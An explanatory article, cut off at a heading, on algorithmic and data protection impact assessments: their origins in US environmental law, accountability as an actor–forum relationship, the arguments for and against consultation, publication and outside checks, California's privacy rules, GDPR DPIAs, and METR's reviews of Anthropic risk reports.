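# Consultation, Publication and Regulatory Audit of AI and Data Impact Assessments

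## What an impact assessment is and how it holds anyone to account

An impact assessment is a structured study of how a planned project or system may affect people and what its owner will do about those effects. Organisations write one before the project starts and sometimes revise it as the project runs. Governments first required these studies for projects that could damage the environment, and later for databases of personal information. Since about 2017, researchers and lawmakers have extended the idea to software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment. A study of such software is called an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA).

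The organisation that wants to use a system usually also assesses it, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt the result. Critics therefore ask that the organisation consult the people affected and publish the assessment, and that someone outside the organisation check it. How much these measures achieve depends on what the assessment includes and who can act on its findings.

### The steps, in one example

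A hypothetical county welfare office receives 40,000 applications for housing benefit a year. Staff pick 2,000 at random for a detailed check, which delays the applicant's money by six weeks. A vendor now offers software that scores every application for likely errors, so staff could check the 2,000 with the highest scores instead.

The office first decides whether it needs an assessment. Organisations often use a short screening form for this. The Department of Commerce's *Privacy Impact Assessments* page, for example, pairs the full assessment with a "privacy threshold analysis". Software that can delay somebody's rent clearly needs a full assessment, unlike a spelling checker. Next the office describes which data the system uses, what the score predicts, what staff do with a high score and whether they may ignore it. Much of this information is known only to the vendor. Then the office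 lists the people affected, starting with applicants but including their children and landlords, whom a late payment also affects even though they never use the software.

The fourth step, estimating harms, is the hardest because it needs a comparison. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, point out that assessors measure effects against a world in which the project does not happen, which makes the exercise partly a thought experiment. If 3% of applications, or 1,200, contain a serious error, the random check catches about 60 of them and delays 1,940 households whose forms were correct. When run on last year's applications, the software picks 2,000, of which 500 contain errors, so it would delay only 1,500 households with correct forms. But 900 of those 1,500 live on irregular earnings, a group that makes up a tenth of all applicants. The random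 check needlessly delays about 194 households in that group, so the software would raise their chance of a needless wait from one in twenty to nearly one in four.

The office uses this to choose safeguards. It might pay a provisional benefit during the check, or remove month-to-month changes in income from the data the software uses. Somebody with authority then makes a separate decision about whether to buy the system, change it or drop it. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that an assessment by itself does not reduce the harms it identifies.

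Finally, the office reviews the system in use, perhaps after six months, and compares the real delays with the forecast. Watkins and colleagues describe a trade-off in timing, since a study done beforehand can still change the design, while one done afterwards can detect effects that nobody was able to predict, which may matter most.

### How it differs from an audit or a technical evaluation

Two narrower exercises are often treated as impact assessments. A technical evaluation measures how well the software does its task. In the county, a quarter of the software's picks contain errors, compared with 3% of random picks. A bias audit compares results between groups, and here it would show that the software wrongly flags 23% of correct applicants with irregular earnings and under 2% of everyone else. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessments by the New York research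 institute Data & Society, uses "auditing" to mean comparing a system with a benchmark and judging whether the gap is acceptable.

An impact assessment can use both sets of figures, but it must also cover what six weeks without money does to a family, whether another way of finding errors would do less damage, and whether the office should use the software at all. Data & Society therefore distinguishes impacts, which an institution can measure, such as the rate of false flags, from the harms people live through, such as an eviction. A system can also cause harm while working as intended. The institute's example is facial recognition, which may deter people from joining a protest even if it never misidentifies anyone. Similarly, the county could pass a bias audit by flagging every group at the same rate and still leave 1,500 households short of rent.

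### Where the form comes from

The model for impact assessments is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970. It was the first federal statute to use an "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Lynton Caldwell, a professor of government, had told Congress that a declaration of environmental policy would need a way to force agencies to act on it, and Congress added a requirement that agencies write a "detailed statement".

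The current version of U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. The responsible official must set out the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harms of going ahead, any irreversible use of federal resources, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency must obtain comments from other agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement and comments available to the public. It must also ask for public comment when it announces that it will prepare a statement. A project's sponsor may draft the statement, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for its contents.

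None of this obliges an agency to choose the less harmful option, and the Act does not stop it from causing a harm it has properly described. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in a dispute over an 88-mile railway in Utah that courts owe agencies substantial deference in such cases, as summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The opinion described the Act as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

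Privacy impact assessments extended the impact assessment to personal data. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002, in the copy kept by the advocacy group EPIC, requires each federal agency to assess new systems that hold identifiable information, to have its Chief Information Officer or an equivalent official review the assessment, and to publish it "if practicable". Agencies may withhold an assessment if publishing it would raise security concerns or reveal classified or sensitive information. The *Privacy Impact Assessments* page of FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, lists three modest purposes: ensuring that the agency handles data lawfully, determining the risks of collecting and sharing it, and examining protections and alternatives. How agencies should apply these assessments to AI remains unsettled. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the federal audit office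 GAO, recommends more direction from the White House budget office and criticizes the government-wide guidance in particular for not explaining how to assess the privacy risks of AI systems.

Proposals for algorithmic impact assessments came about fifteen years later, and Data & Society reviewed several of them. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed assessments in 2017 for public agencies that buy predictive software, mainly in criminal justice. The AI Now Institute, another research group, published a fuller framework in 2018, and Canada's government made a questionnaire compulsory for its own departments the next year. A 2019 bill in the US Congress would have made large companies assess their systems but let them keep the results private. The EU, meanwhile, had introduced data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) for high-risk uses of personal data. Data & Society found no agreement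 among the algorithmic schemes on who should report what to whom.

US environmental impact assessment has weakened since other kinds of impact assessment borrowed from it. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, finalized the repeal of the government-wide rules under the Act. Several departments have also rewritten their own procedures. The new procedures generally narrow opportunities for public comment and make it optional to publish a draft environmental impact statement, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*. Writers on AI who cite environmental assessment as the strong example are mostly referring to the older rules.

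### Actor and forum

Most of the literature on algorithmic accountability relies on a definition that the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens published in 2007. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this view, nobody can build accountability into software or a document. A welfare office that posts a frank assessment on its website has been open, but it becomes accountable only when another body can question it and make it change its conduct.

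Data & Society illustrates the relationship with a gas project. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired a consultancy, which surveyed soil, water, wildlife and historic remains, and compared the company's plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management then reviewed the study, opened it to public comment and decided on the permit. Anadarko was the actor and the bureau was the forum. Because the bureau could have refused the permit, the company had a reason to take the study seriously.

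The relationship fails when one organisation fills both roles, which Data & Society call "actor/forum collapse". In 2018, Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its part in the violence in Myanmar. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and Facebook published their report, but Facebook alone decided which recommendations to follow. The report also avoided the word "refugee", although more than half a million Rohingya had fled the country. Metcalf and colleagues see the same defect in US agencies' privacy assessments, because each agency declares its own assessment adequate. An external forum can also fail if it is "toothless", with no power to demand a change.

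If the forum is a regulator that deals with the same companies every week, it may come to see matters as they do. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the public as a third party that can challenge the forum, usually in court. Opponents of a development, for example, can argue that its environmental assessment left out an important effect, measured one badly, or should have led to a less harmful design. This route works poorly for algorithmic harms, because US federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a breach of procedure alone does not count. A federal court would probably not hear an applicant who complained only that the welfare office had skipped its consultation.

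### Ten components

Data & Society compared assessments in five fields (environmental, fiscal, human rights, data protection and privacy) and found the same ten components in each. Regimes fill in these components differently. The right-hand column below shows them filled in for the imaginary county.

| Component | What it settles | The county's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Which law or norm gives the assessment force | A state law on automated decisions |
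| Actors and forum | Who answers to whom | The welfare office answers to a state regulator |
| Catalysing event | What triggers the assessment | The plan to buy the software |
| Time frame | Whether the study comes before use, after it or both | Before purchase, then after six months |
| Public access | Who can read it | Anyone, on the office's website |
| Public consultation | Whose views the assessors seek | Applicants and tenants' groups |
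| Method | How the assessors estimate effects | A trial on past applications, plus interviews |
| Assessors | Who carries out the study | The office's own analysts |
| Impacts | What they measure | Needless delays, by group |
| Harms and redress | What people suffer and how they get a remedy | Missed rent; appeals and back payment |

Public access and public consultation correspond to two of the critics' demands. The demand for an outside check involves two components, the assessors and the forum, and it is easy to credit an organisation with a check it does not have. Anadarko's consultants came from outside the company, but they wrote the study that needed checking, and the bureau checked it.

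The list is useful for describing a regime but weaker as evidence about which arrangements work, because it comes from a reading of laws, reports and histories, and the same small circle of researchers wrote all the studies cited here that use it. Watkins and colleagues say that evidence was lacking on whether AIAs would be effective, or even desirable.

### Legitimacy and the three scales

"Sources of legitimacy" in the table means roughly legal or social backing. In the fuller sense, a decision is legitimate if it deserves acceptance from the people it affects because of how the organisation reached it and who could challenge it. Acceptance alone is weak evidence of legitimacy, since applicants in the county won't object to software they don't know exists. Conversely, a family may resent a six-week delay and still concede that the office heard people like them and that a regulator could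 have stopped it.

Consultation, publication and outside checks can each be weak or strong, and a law that requires "consultation" may require very little. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which Data & Society cite, ranks ways of involving the public from token gestures to real power. Publication and outside checks can be ranked from weak to strong in the same way.

| | Consultation | Publication | Outside check |
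|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Survey: people answer questions that the organisation chose | Register entry: a line shows that the system exists | Filing: a regulator receives the assessment and need not read it |
| | Comment: people respond to a draft and get a reasoned reply | Summary: the main risks and safeguards | Desk review: an outsider reads the assessment and gives an opinion |
| | Joint work: people help to shape the system before the decision | Redacted text: the assessment with passages removed | Examination: an outsider tests the system or sees the underlying records |
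| Strongest | Veto: the system cannot go ahead without their agreement | Full text | Inspection with sanctions: a regulator can demand records, order changes and impose penalties |

A veto goes beyond consultation, which only means seeking people's views, but it belongs on the scale because it shows how far most consultation falls short of giving people a say in the decision. Watkins and colleagues make the related point that an assessment's legitimacy depends partly on participation, but participation does not make an organisation accountable to those who took part. The publication scale does not measure whether the people affected can use what is published, and a full text may be too long and technical for most of them.

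A regime can rank high on one scale and low on another. The environmental procedure that Data & Society described in 2021 combined publication of the full text with public comment and, for a private developer like Anadarko, review by an agency that could refuse the permit. US privacy assessments are also often published in full. However, Data & Society reports that their consultation can consist of only notifying people, which ranks below a survey. The required reviewer is an official of the agency that wrote the assessment.

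## Why consultation, publication and outside checks are demanded, and the case against each

People who want organisations to consult those affected by a system have different reasons for wanting it, and the kind of consultation that would satisfy them depends on those reasons. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, reviewed US and EU laws and official guidance that call for involving affected groups, and concluded that lawmakers cannot design such involvement well until they can state its purpose. Three purposes recur in the debate: learning about harms, giving people a say over those who hold power over them, and making up for the disadvantages of groups that ordinary politics neglects.

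### Knowledge, democracy and equality

The argument from knowledge is that people affected by a system notice harms that its designers miss. In the imaginary county of the previous section, analysts can calculate that the new software would needlessly delay housing benefit for 900 households with irregular earnings, but they may not know why it flags so many of them. A cleaner who works job by job could explain that the form asks for last month's income but her agency pays her late, so the figure she enters in good faith never matches her bank records. She could add that her landlord sends an eviction notice after four weeks, which makes a six-week delay far worse for her than a three-week one. The county might then fix the form before buying any software.

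Kaminski and Malgieri describe Diverse Voices, a University of Washington method based on this idea. A small number of "experiential experts", people who live with the situation in question or are close to someone who does, are asked to criticise a draft policy or design. The method's developers want to find some of the problems cheaply and do not claim to find all of them.

The democratic argument would hold even if the cleaner had nothing new to report. An office that can hold back her rent has power over her, and on this view people subject to power should have a say in how others use it. Political scientists use the term "throughput legitimacy" for legitimacy that comes from how an institution makes its decisions, rather than from who elected it or how well things turn out. Kaminski and Malgieri think the argument applies especially to AI, because companies make many of the important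 choices about these systems out of sight of voters and legislators.

An open invitation to comment may favour people with time, confidence and a good lawyer. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe objects that general calls for public participation assume an equality of political power that does not exist. Kaminski and Malgieri, who draw heavily on Okidegbe, call the alternative "participation equity", in which lawmakers reserve a place for the groups that a system is most likely to harm. In the most demanding version, those groups can stop its use. The French data protection regulator found that the people who lodged complaints with data protection authorities were mostly men with good educations, incomes and social positions. Kaminski and Malgieri suspect that the same people also do most of the objecting and appealing. If so, rights that everybody holds may mainly protect those who need them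 least.

These arguments lead to different forms of consultation. To learn about harms, the county could interview a dozen applicants. To give applicants a say, it would need a body that can credibly speak for all of them, and it would have to respond to that body. Households with irregular earnings are a tenth of applicants but bear most of the risk, so the argument from equality would give them much more than a tenth of the influence.

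### Objections to consultation

Critics complain that participants are unrepresentative. They are often activists or professionals, and even a panel drawn from a disadvantaged group may consist of its most privileged members, a problem philosophers call elite capture. This objection damages the democratic argument for consultation more than the argument from knowledge. If the cleaner is right about her pay dates, the county can confirm it from bank records, whether or not she is typical. To improve representation, Okidegbe suggests choosing community members roughly as courts choose jurors, and Kaminski and Malgieri point to bodies that already represent people, such as trade unions. Someone still has to decide which groups count as affected, and most laws leave that decision to the organisation launching the system.

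Consultation also takes work, for which participants usually aren't paid. A tenants' group with two staff cannot read every assessment in the state, and Kaminski and Malgieri expect such groups to burn out, particularly if their advice has no effect. They want public money for participants, perhaps from fines or a tax on technology companies, because people paid by a company may find it harder to oppose it. They admit that politicians show little interest in this. They also suggest consulting on general policy more often, so that groups don't have to repeat themselves for every product. That would save a lot of effort, but a statewide discussion of benefit software would probably never cover the wording of one county's income question.

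Consultation causes delay, which people who favour it tend to pass over. Suppose the county's consultation postpones the software by three months. The random checks that continue meanwhile needlessly delay about 485 households, whereas the software would have delayed 375, so 110 extra households wait six weeks for their rent. About 175 fewer households with irregular earnings wait, but about 285 more of the other households do. Whether the pause is worth it depends on how much worse a delay is for the first group, and the county can hardly find that out without asking them. Spending the same three months consulting on a spelling checker would be a waste, which is an argument for reserving serious consultation for systems that can do serious harm.

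The most damaging charge against consultation is that it changes nothing. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at companies that develop AI and three outside experts about public participation. One interviewee recalled a project whose staff were told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Others described work that was expensive, had no clear owner and earned no recognition inside the company. The researchers concluded that participants got no decision-making power and that their input had little lasting impact. Twelve interviews, held between September 2022 and January 2023, can't show how common this is, and the companies were developing AI rather than carrying out legally required assessments. But most of the interviewees had volunteered because they knew and cared about participation, so it is unlikely to work better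 at companies without such people.

A larger collection of cases looks more encouraging, mainly because of how its author selected them. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 AI projects with public participation and classed 39 as led by communities, 26 as joint design and only 6 as public consultation. To be included, a project needed a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes most token exercises. Mushkani warns against using the figures to estimate how common each type is. Even among these projects, participants helped define the problem in 85 cases and develop the model in 9.

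### What happened in environmental decisions

Environmental policy has a much longer record. Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, in *Democracy in Practice* (2002), surveyed 239 published case studies of public participation in environmental decisions. In most cases with relevant evidence, participants had improved the decision, for example by contributing information or a new option. More intensive processes, such as negotiation and standing advisory committees, did better than public meetings and hearings. The US National Research Council reviewed the wider literature in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) and concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when agencies do it well. It also found that poor participation can make matters worse.

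This moderately supports consultation but gives weaker support to the comment period, the form that lawmakers copy most readily. Researchers are more likely to write up a lively negotiation than a hearing that nobody attended, so published cases probably overstate how well participation works. It is also hard to tell why an agency changed its plan. An agency that moves a road after 4,000 people object may have found the objections persuasive, or its lawyers may have pointed out that the objectors could sue. Commenters could sue under US environmental law, so an AI rule that copies the comment period without that right would probably have weaker results.

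### From stakeholders to rights-holders

Kaminski and Malgieri would close this gap by making the duty to consult harder to ignore. A regulator could require companies to report every objection they override. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in the US Congress, would have made companies record which recommendations they rejected and why. Reporting is a modest step, but companies would have to write down their reasons, and a regulator could later ask whether those reasons were sound.

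They also want the law to call the people affected "rights-holders" instead of "stakeholders". A company can weigh a stakeholder's interest, such as a tenant's, against those of its shareholders and its vendor, but it may not simply trade away a rights-holder's claims, for instance to privacy or equal treatment, which courts or regulators can enforce. The proposal would let people exercise such rights as a group. If enough applicants contested the county's software, the county would have to reassess it and notify the regulator, and a very high number of challenges could take the system out of use. One successful challenge might also reopen the decisions of everyone in the same position.

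The reframing has a stronger legal basis in Europe, whose Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy and personal data, than in the US, where the Constitution gives individuals no privacy right against companies. It also brings back some of the earlier objections. Kaminski and Malgieri concede that if affected groups are given strong powers, the best-resourced among them could capture those powers, and that strict duties could overwhelm small companies. One weakness of a threshold based on the number of challenges is that the people most at risk may be the least likely to file one. Kaminski and Malgieri therefore insist that silence should never count as evidence that a system is harmless.

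### Publication, and the reasons to hold back

The AI Now Institute's 2018 framework for public agencies shows what publication is meant to make possible. Before acquiring a new automated system, an agency would publish a list of its existing and proposed systems, together with its own assessments of them. The public would then comment, and the agency would answer their questions. Finally, anyone who thought the agency's assessment was inadequate or had ignored a harm could challenge the agency before an oversight body or a court. The framework also called for outside researchers to have continuing access to the systems.

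Each step depends on the one before. People can't comment on software they haven't heard of, and they can't challenge it without something definite to dispute, such as a figure or a promise. Publication also helps people the organisation never thought to consult. If the imaginary county publishes its trial results, a neighbouring county considering the same vendor can read them, and a statistician might notice that the trial used the previous year's form.

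Companies object that publication would give away trade secrets. Kaminski and Malgieri consider these worries largely overblown, and they are right about most of an assessment. A competitor cannot rebuild the county's software from knowing that it wrongly flags 23% of correct applicants with irregular earnings. The exact list of inputs and their weights might have commercial value, but most readers need neither. AI Now proposed that agencies use their contracts to make vendors waive secrecy claims over information needed for accountability, such as test results. This works if the buyer can go elsewhere, but a small county with only one available vendor has much less power to insist.

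Security is a better reason to withhold some details. If applicants learn that the software ignores differences in income below $200, a dishonest applicant can understate income by $190. Publishing that the software compares stated income with bank records carries little such risk and helps honest applicants avoid mistakes. Most disputes of this kind concern particular numbers and technical details, which rarely justify keeping the entire document secret. US privacy law lets agencies withhold assessments on security grounds, but the agency itself judges whether those grounds are good.

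The objection that publication discourages candour is harder to answer. Staff who expect a journalist to read their assessment may leave out a warning that the system could get somebody evicted, and without that warning the assessment is useless to the managers who must decide. It is difficult to know how often this happens, because omitted warnings leave no trace. Secrecy only partly solves the problem. A court can order a company to hand over an unpublished assessment in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer has reason to water it down anyway.

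The usual compromises are summaries and redaction. Readers of a redacted document can see that two pages are missing from the section on error rates and demand to know why. A summary is easier to read, but readers can't see what it omits. The county could truthfully write that its software "reduces needless delays by 23%", since the number falls from 1,940 to 1,500, and never mention that needless delays for households with irregular earnings rise from 194 to 900. If a law allows summaries in place of full assessments, it should therefore list the facts they must contain, with results by group near the top, and somebody outside should compare the summary with the full text.

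### California: telling the regulator instead of the public

California's privacy rules, by contrast, give the public almost no role. Under the final regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a business must assess the risks before it begins certain uses of personal information, including selling it or using automated technology to make significant decisions about people. For uses already under way on that date, it has until 31 December 2027. The first filing with the California Privacy Protection Agency is due by 1 April 2028 and covers assessments from 2026 and 2027.

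In that filing, the business reports how many assessments it carried out and what categories of information they covered, and an executive attests that the business did them. The filing does not include the assessments themselves, but the agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, and the business then has 30 days to produce them. No rule requires the business to publish anything.

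The agency softened the rules as it drafted them. As Kaminski and Malgieri recount, a December 2023 discussion draft would have made certain businesses explain why they had not consulted outsiders, such as consumers or advocacy groups. The November 2024 proposal said only that an assessment "may involve external parties", and the final version also leaves consultation optional. The 2024 proposal would still have required businesses to send the agency an abridged version of each assessment, but the final rules dropped that requirement.

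Keeping reports unpublished but letting an agency request them has some merit. A business can be frank about its risks without informing its competitors, and it cannot know in advance which reports the agency will request. An agency that regularly demanded a sample, read it closely and penalised poor work could achieve more than publishing reports that nobody reads. But the benefit depends on the agency doing this, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does. The people whose data a business uses also cannot point out a false statement in a report they have never seen. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest a compromise in which regulators pass results, such as error rates for different groups, to organisations that represent the people affected.

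### Outside checks and the problem of box-ticking

One argument for an outside check is that whoever writes an assessment usually works for people who want the project to go ahead, while an outsider has less reason to overlook a bad result. Kaminski and Malgieri add that involving third parties, an arrangement called "tripartism", makes a regulator less dependent on the companies it oversees.

It is less clear how much an outsider can find out. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst argues that assessments are most useful where a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, and where the only people able to estimate them have little incentive to do so. A regulator then cannot write a complete list of tests because it does not know what to test for, so it has to ask open-ended questions and rely on the company to answer in good faith. Scholars call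 this collaborative governance, and Selbst considers some of it unavoidable when the industry holds the expertise.

When a company has to answer an open-ended question such as "How could this system harm people?", lawyers and managers who want to avoid liability and protect profits decide how to answer it. The question becomes a template with a row for each type of harm, and staff learn which answers get a project approved. Research on "legal managerialism", on which Selbst draws, describes how companies reinterpret legal duties in this way until compliance means having the right paperwork. A stricter law might not help much, because if the regulator replaced the open question with a fixed checklist, companies could still comply by filling in boxes.

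Outside assessors could challenge a company's answers, but Selbst doubts that paid ones would do this well, because they would depend on the industry for income and attract clients by being easy to work with. He saw early signs of this in the unregulated market for algorithm audits, where some firms offered "collaborative" audits and companies used the results for publicity. A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditor and billing the company. It would still need auditors who understand the system, and the people who understand it best often work for the company that sells it.

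A weak check may also be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems. A reviewer who reads only the county's assessment might approve a clear and honest document without discovering that the trial data were out of date. The reviewer would need to see the applications themselves to catch that.

Selbst nevertheless supports assessments, which he says have two aims. One is to make companies think early about social effects, though he expects their incentives to work against this, at least in the short term. The other is to leave a record from which lawmakers can learn, which can succeed even if many companies comply half-heartedly. He suggests that regulators study how companies build software and ask for documents at points where the work naturally pauses. He hopes documentation will eventually become a professional habit and need less enforcement. The argument is plausible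 where somebody collects and compares the records. It fits California's scheme poorly, because the agency will routinely receive counts of assessments, from which it can learn very little about harm.

### Access without publication: METR and Anthropic

Some outside reviewers see far more than the public does. A recent example is the AI developer Anthropic, which writes reports on catastrophic risks from its models and gives them to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. These reports are not statutory impact assessments and don't concern a decision about a particular group of people, but they show what a reader gains and loses when only the reviewer has access to the evidence.

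Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on additional confidential material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR has no legal powers, but it apparently obtained a correction. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had already discussed.

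The terms of access varied over the following months. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the company's risk reporting for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much wider access, including extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

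On the same day METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Here METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

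Readers of these documents learn the reviewer's verdict, where the reviewer disagrees with the company, and roughly what is missing, which is much better than an unexplained seal of approval. They still cannot check whether the hidden evidence supports the verdict, so they have to rely on METR's competence and independence. The October review, which had narrow access, was published without redactions, while the November study, which had wide access, had most of its best evidence redacted. Two cases prove little, but this pattern is to be expected, because a reviewer with wider access sees more confidential material that it cannot publish. Anthropic also granted the access by agreement, so METR is in a weaker position than a regulator that can demand documents.

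### Whether one safeguard can replace another

Kaminski and Malgieri call participation "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability, but whether it is necessary depends on the reason for wanting it. The county might learn as much about harms from a good file of past complaints and appeals as from a round of interviews, but the file cannot replace consultation if applicants are entitled to a say. Publication is not always necessary either. A regulator might properly examine a system for detecting organised fraud in private, provided that the regulator sees everything and the public knows the examination took place. An outside check is the hardest to do without, because consultation and publication both rely on what the organisation chooses to reveal. Someone reading the county's published assessment, for example, cannot tell whether the figure of 900 households should have been 1,400.

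Consultation, publication and outside checks together do not guarantee a good decision. The county could interview applicants, publish every page, pass a thorough inspection and then buy the software unchanged. US environmental law has worked in much this way for decades. The county's process would lack a power to refuse, or at least a duty to give reasons that someone can challenge. Oakland, Seattle and San José (described in a later section) have each tried to connect public involvement to decisions about technology.

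The safeguards can make up for some of each other's weaknesses, as when an inspector checks whether a redaction was justified or a tenant spots an error in a published table. They can also interfere with each other. Experts who sign a confidentiality agreement may learn much that they can never tell the people affected, and Kaminski and Malgieri worry that lawmakers will treat the experts' access as a reason to leave those people out.

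They give another example from Colorado's AI Act as passed in 2024. A company follows voluntary federal guidance on managing AI risks and consults a community, which objects to the system, but the company goes ahead anyway. The Act does not make the company publish the objection, and because following the guidance gives it a defence against enforcement, the state attorney general may never investigate. In that case, only the company has heard the community's objection. A rule that automatically sent serious objections to the attorney general would add little burden and would give the attorney general a reason to investigate.

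## Data protection impact assessments in the EU and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018, requires companies and public bodies to assess risky uses of personal data before starting them. The UK kept an almost identical version after it left the EU. Unlike California's rules, both versions sometimes require organisations to ask the people affected for their views. But organisations can choose whether to publish their assessments, and most keep them internal unless a regulator asks for them.

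### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 of the GDPR requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article gives three examples: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of other cases.

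A DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people whose data the controller uses (the "data subjects"), and set out measures to address those risks. The controller must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and review the processing against the DPIA when the risk changes.

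If the imaginary welfare office were in England, it would need a DPIA because its software would score every applicant and the score would help decide who waits six weeks for rent money. The most useful part might be the necessity assessment, in which the office would have to consider whether something less intrusive, such as rewording the income question, would prevent enough errors.

Other cases are less obvious, and the controller makes the initial judgement. The EU's data protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, listed nine signs of high risk in their *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), usually known as WP248. The signs include scoring people, monitoring them systematically and using data about vulnerable groups. In most cases a project that shows two of the nine needs a DPIA, and a controller in doubt should do one. Skipping a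 required DPIA, or doing it incorrectly, can bring a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

### Consultation "where appropriate"

Article 35(9) requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial interests, public interests or security. It sets no method or deadline and does not require the controller to respond to the views it receives. The controller also decides whether consultation is appropriate, so an organisation that expects hostile answers has an incentive not to ask.

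WP248, the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, narrows this discretion a little. It suggests seeking views through a general study, a question to staff representatives or a survey of future customers, and adds that asking people to consent to the processing does not count. A controller whose decision differs from the views it received should record its reasons for going ahead or not, and one that decides not to seek views should record why. Acceptable reasons for not consulting include that it would be disproportionate or impracticable, or would compromise the confidentiality of a business plan.

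These requirements are easy to meet. A survey is the weakest form of consultation on the scale in the first section, and the welfare office could satisfy the guidelines with a questionnaire that never mentions the income question. The cleaner whose agency pays her late would then have nowhere to explain the problem. The duty to record reasons is more valuable, but it will deter a careless controller only if someone is reasonably likely to read the reasons.

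The WP248 guidelines list breaches of the consultation duty in paragraph 9 among the failures that can lead to a fine. But a regulator would first have to show that consultation was appropriate and that the controller had no good reason to avoid it.

### Publication, and when the regulator gets a copy

The GDPR does not require controllers to publish DPIAs. The Article 29 Working Party recommended that they consider publishing at least a summary or conclusion, particularly when a public authority's processing affects members of the public. If the full text would reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets, the guidelines allow controllers to publish only a statement that they have carried out a DPIA, which gives readers less information than a decent entry in a public register.

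Under WP248, organisations with similar projects, such as several councils installing similar street cameras, may rely on a single DPIA, but they should then share this reference version or make it public.

Members of the public can also request a UK public body's DPIA under the Freedom of Information Act, although the body may withhold parts of it, for example to protect commercial interests or policing. The Act generally does not cover private companies, so an applicant could use it to request a DPIA from the welfare office but not from the vendor.

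Article 36 sets out when a controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing data. According to WP248, and in line with the GDPR's explanatory recitals, the controller must consult only if the risk remains high after it has chosen its safeguards. Read literally, the article could cover nearly every DPIA, since it applies where processing would carry a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. A controller that consults must give the regulator the full DPIA. If the regulator thinks the planned processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six, and it can use its ordinary powers, including banning the processing.

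This outside check is strong in principle because the regulator sees the whole document in time to stop the project, but whether it happens depends on the controller's own estimate of the remaining risk.

Suppose the welfare office scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies the two, and treats 9 or more as high risk. It gives eviction after a needless delay a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4, for a score of 12. It then promises a provisional payment during the check and lowers the likelihood to 2, which reduces the score to 8. The office no longer has to consult the regulator, so the regulator never receives the file. The regulator might have pointed out that provisional payments in that office usually arrive a month late, which would put the likelihood back at 3.

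WP248 offers some protection against this sort of arithmetic. Its examples of unacceptable remaining risk include significant consequences that people may not overcome, such as a layoff or "financial jeopardy", and eviction seems to belong with them. A regulator can also examine the scores afterwards. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes a recent case in which the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in its own assessment and was still fined under Article 35.

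### The 2026 template

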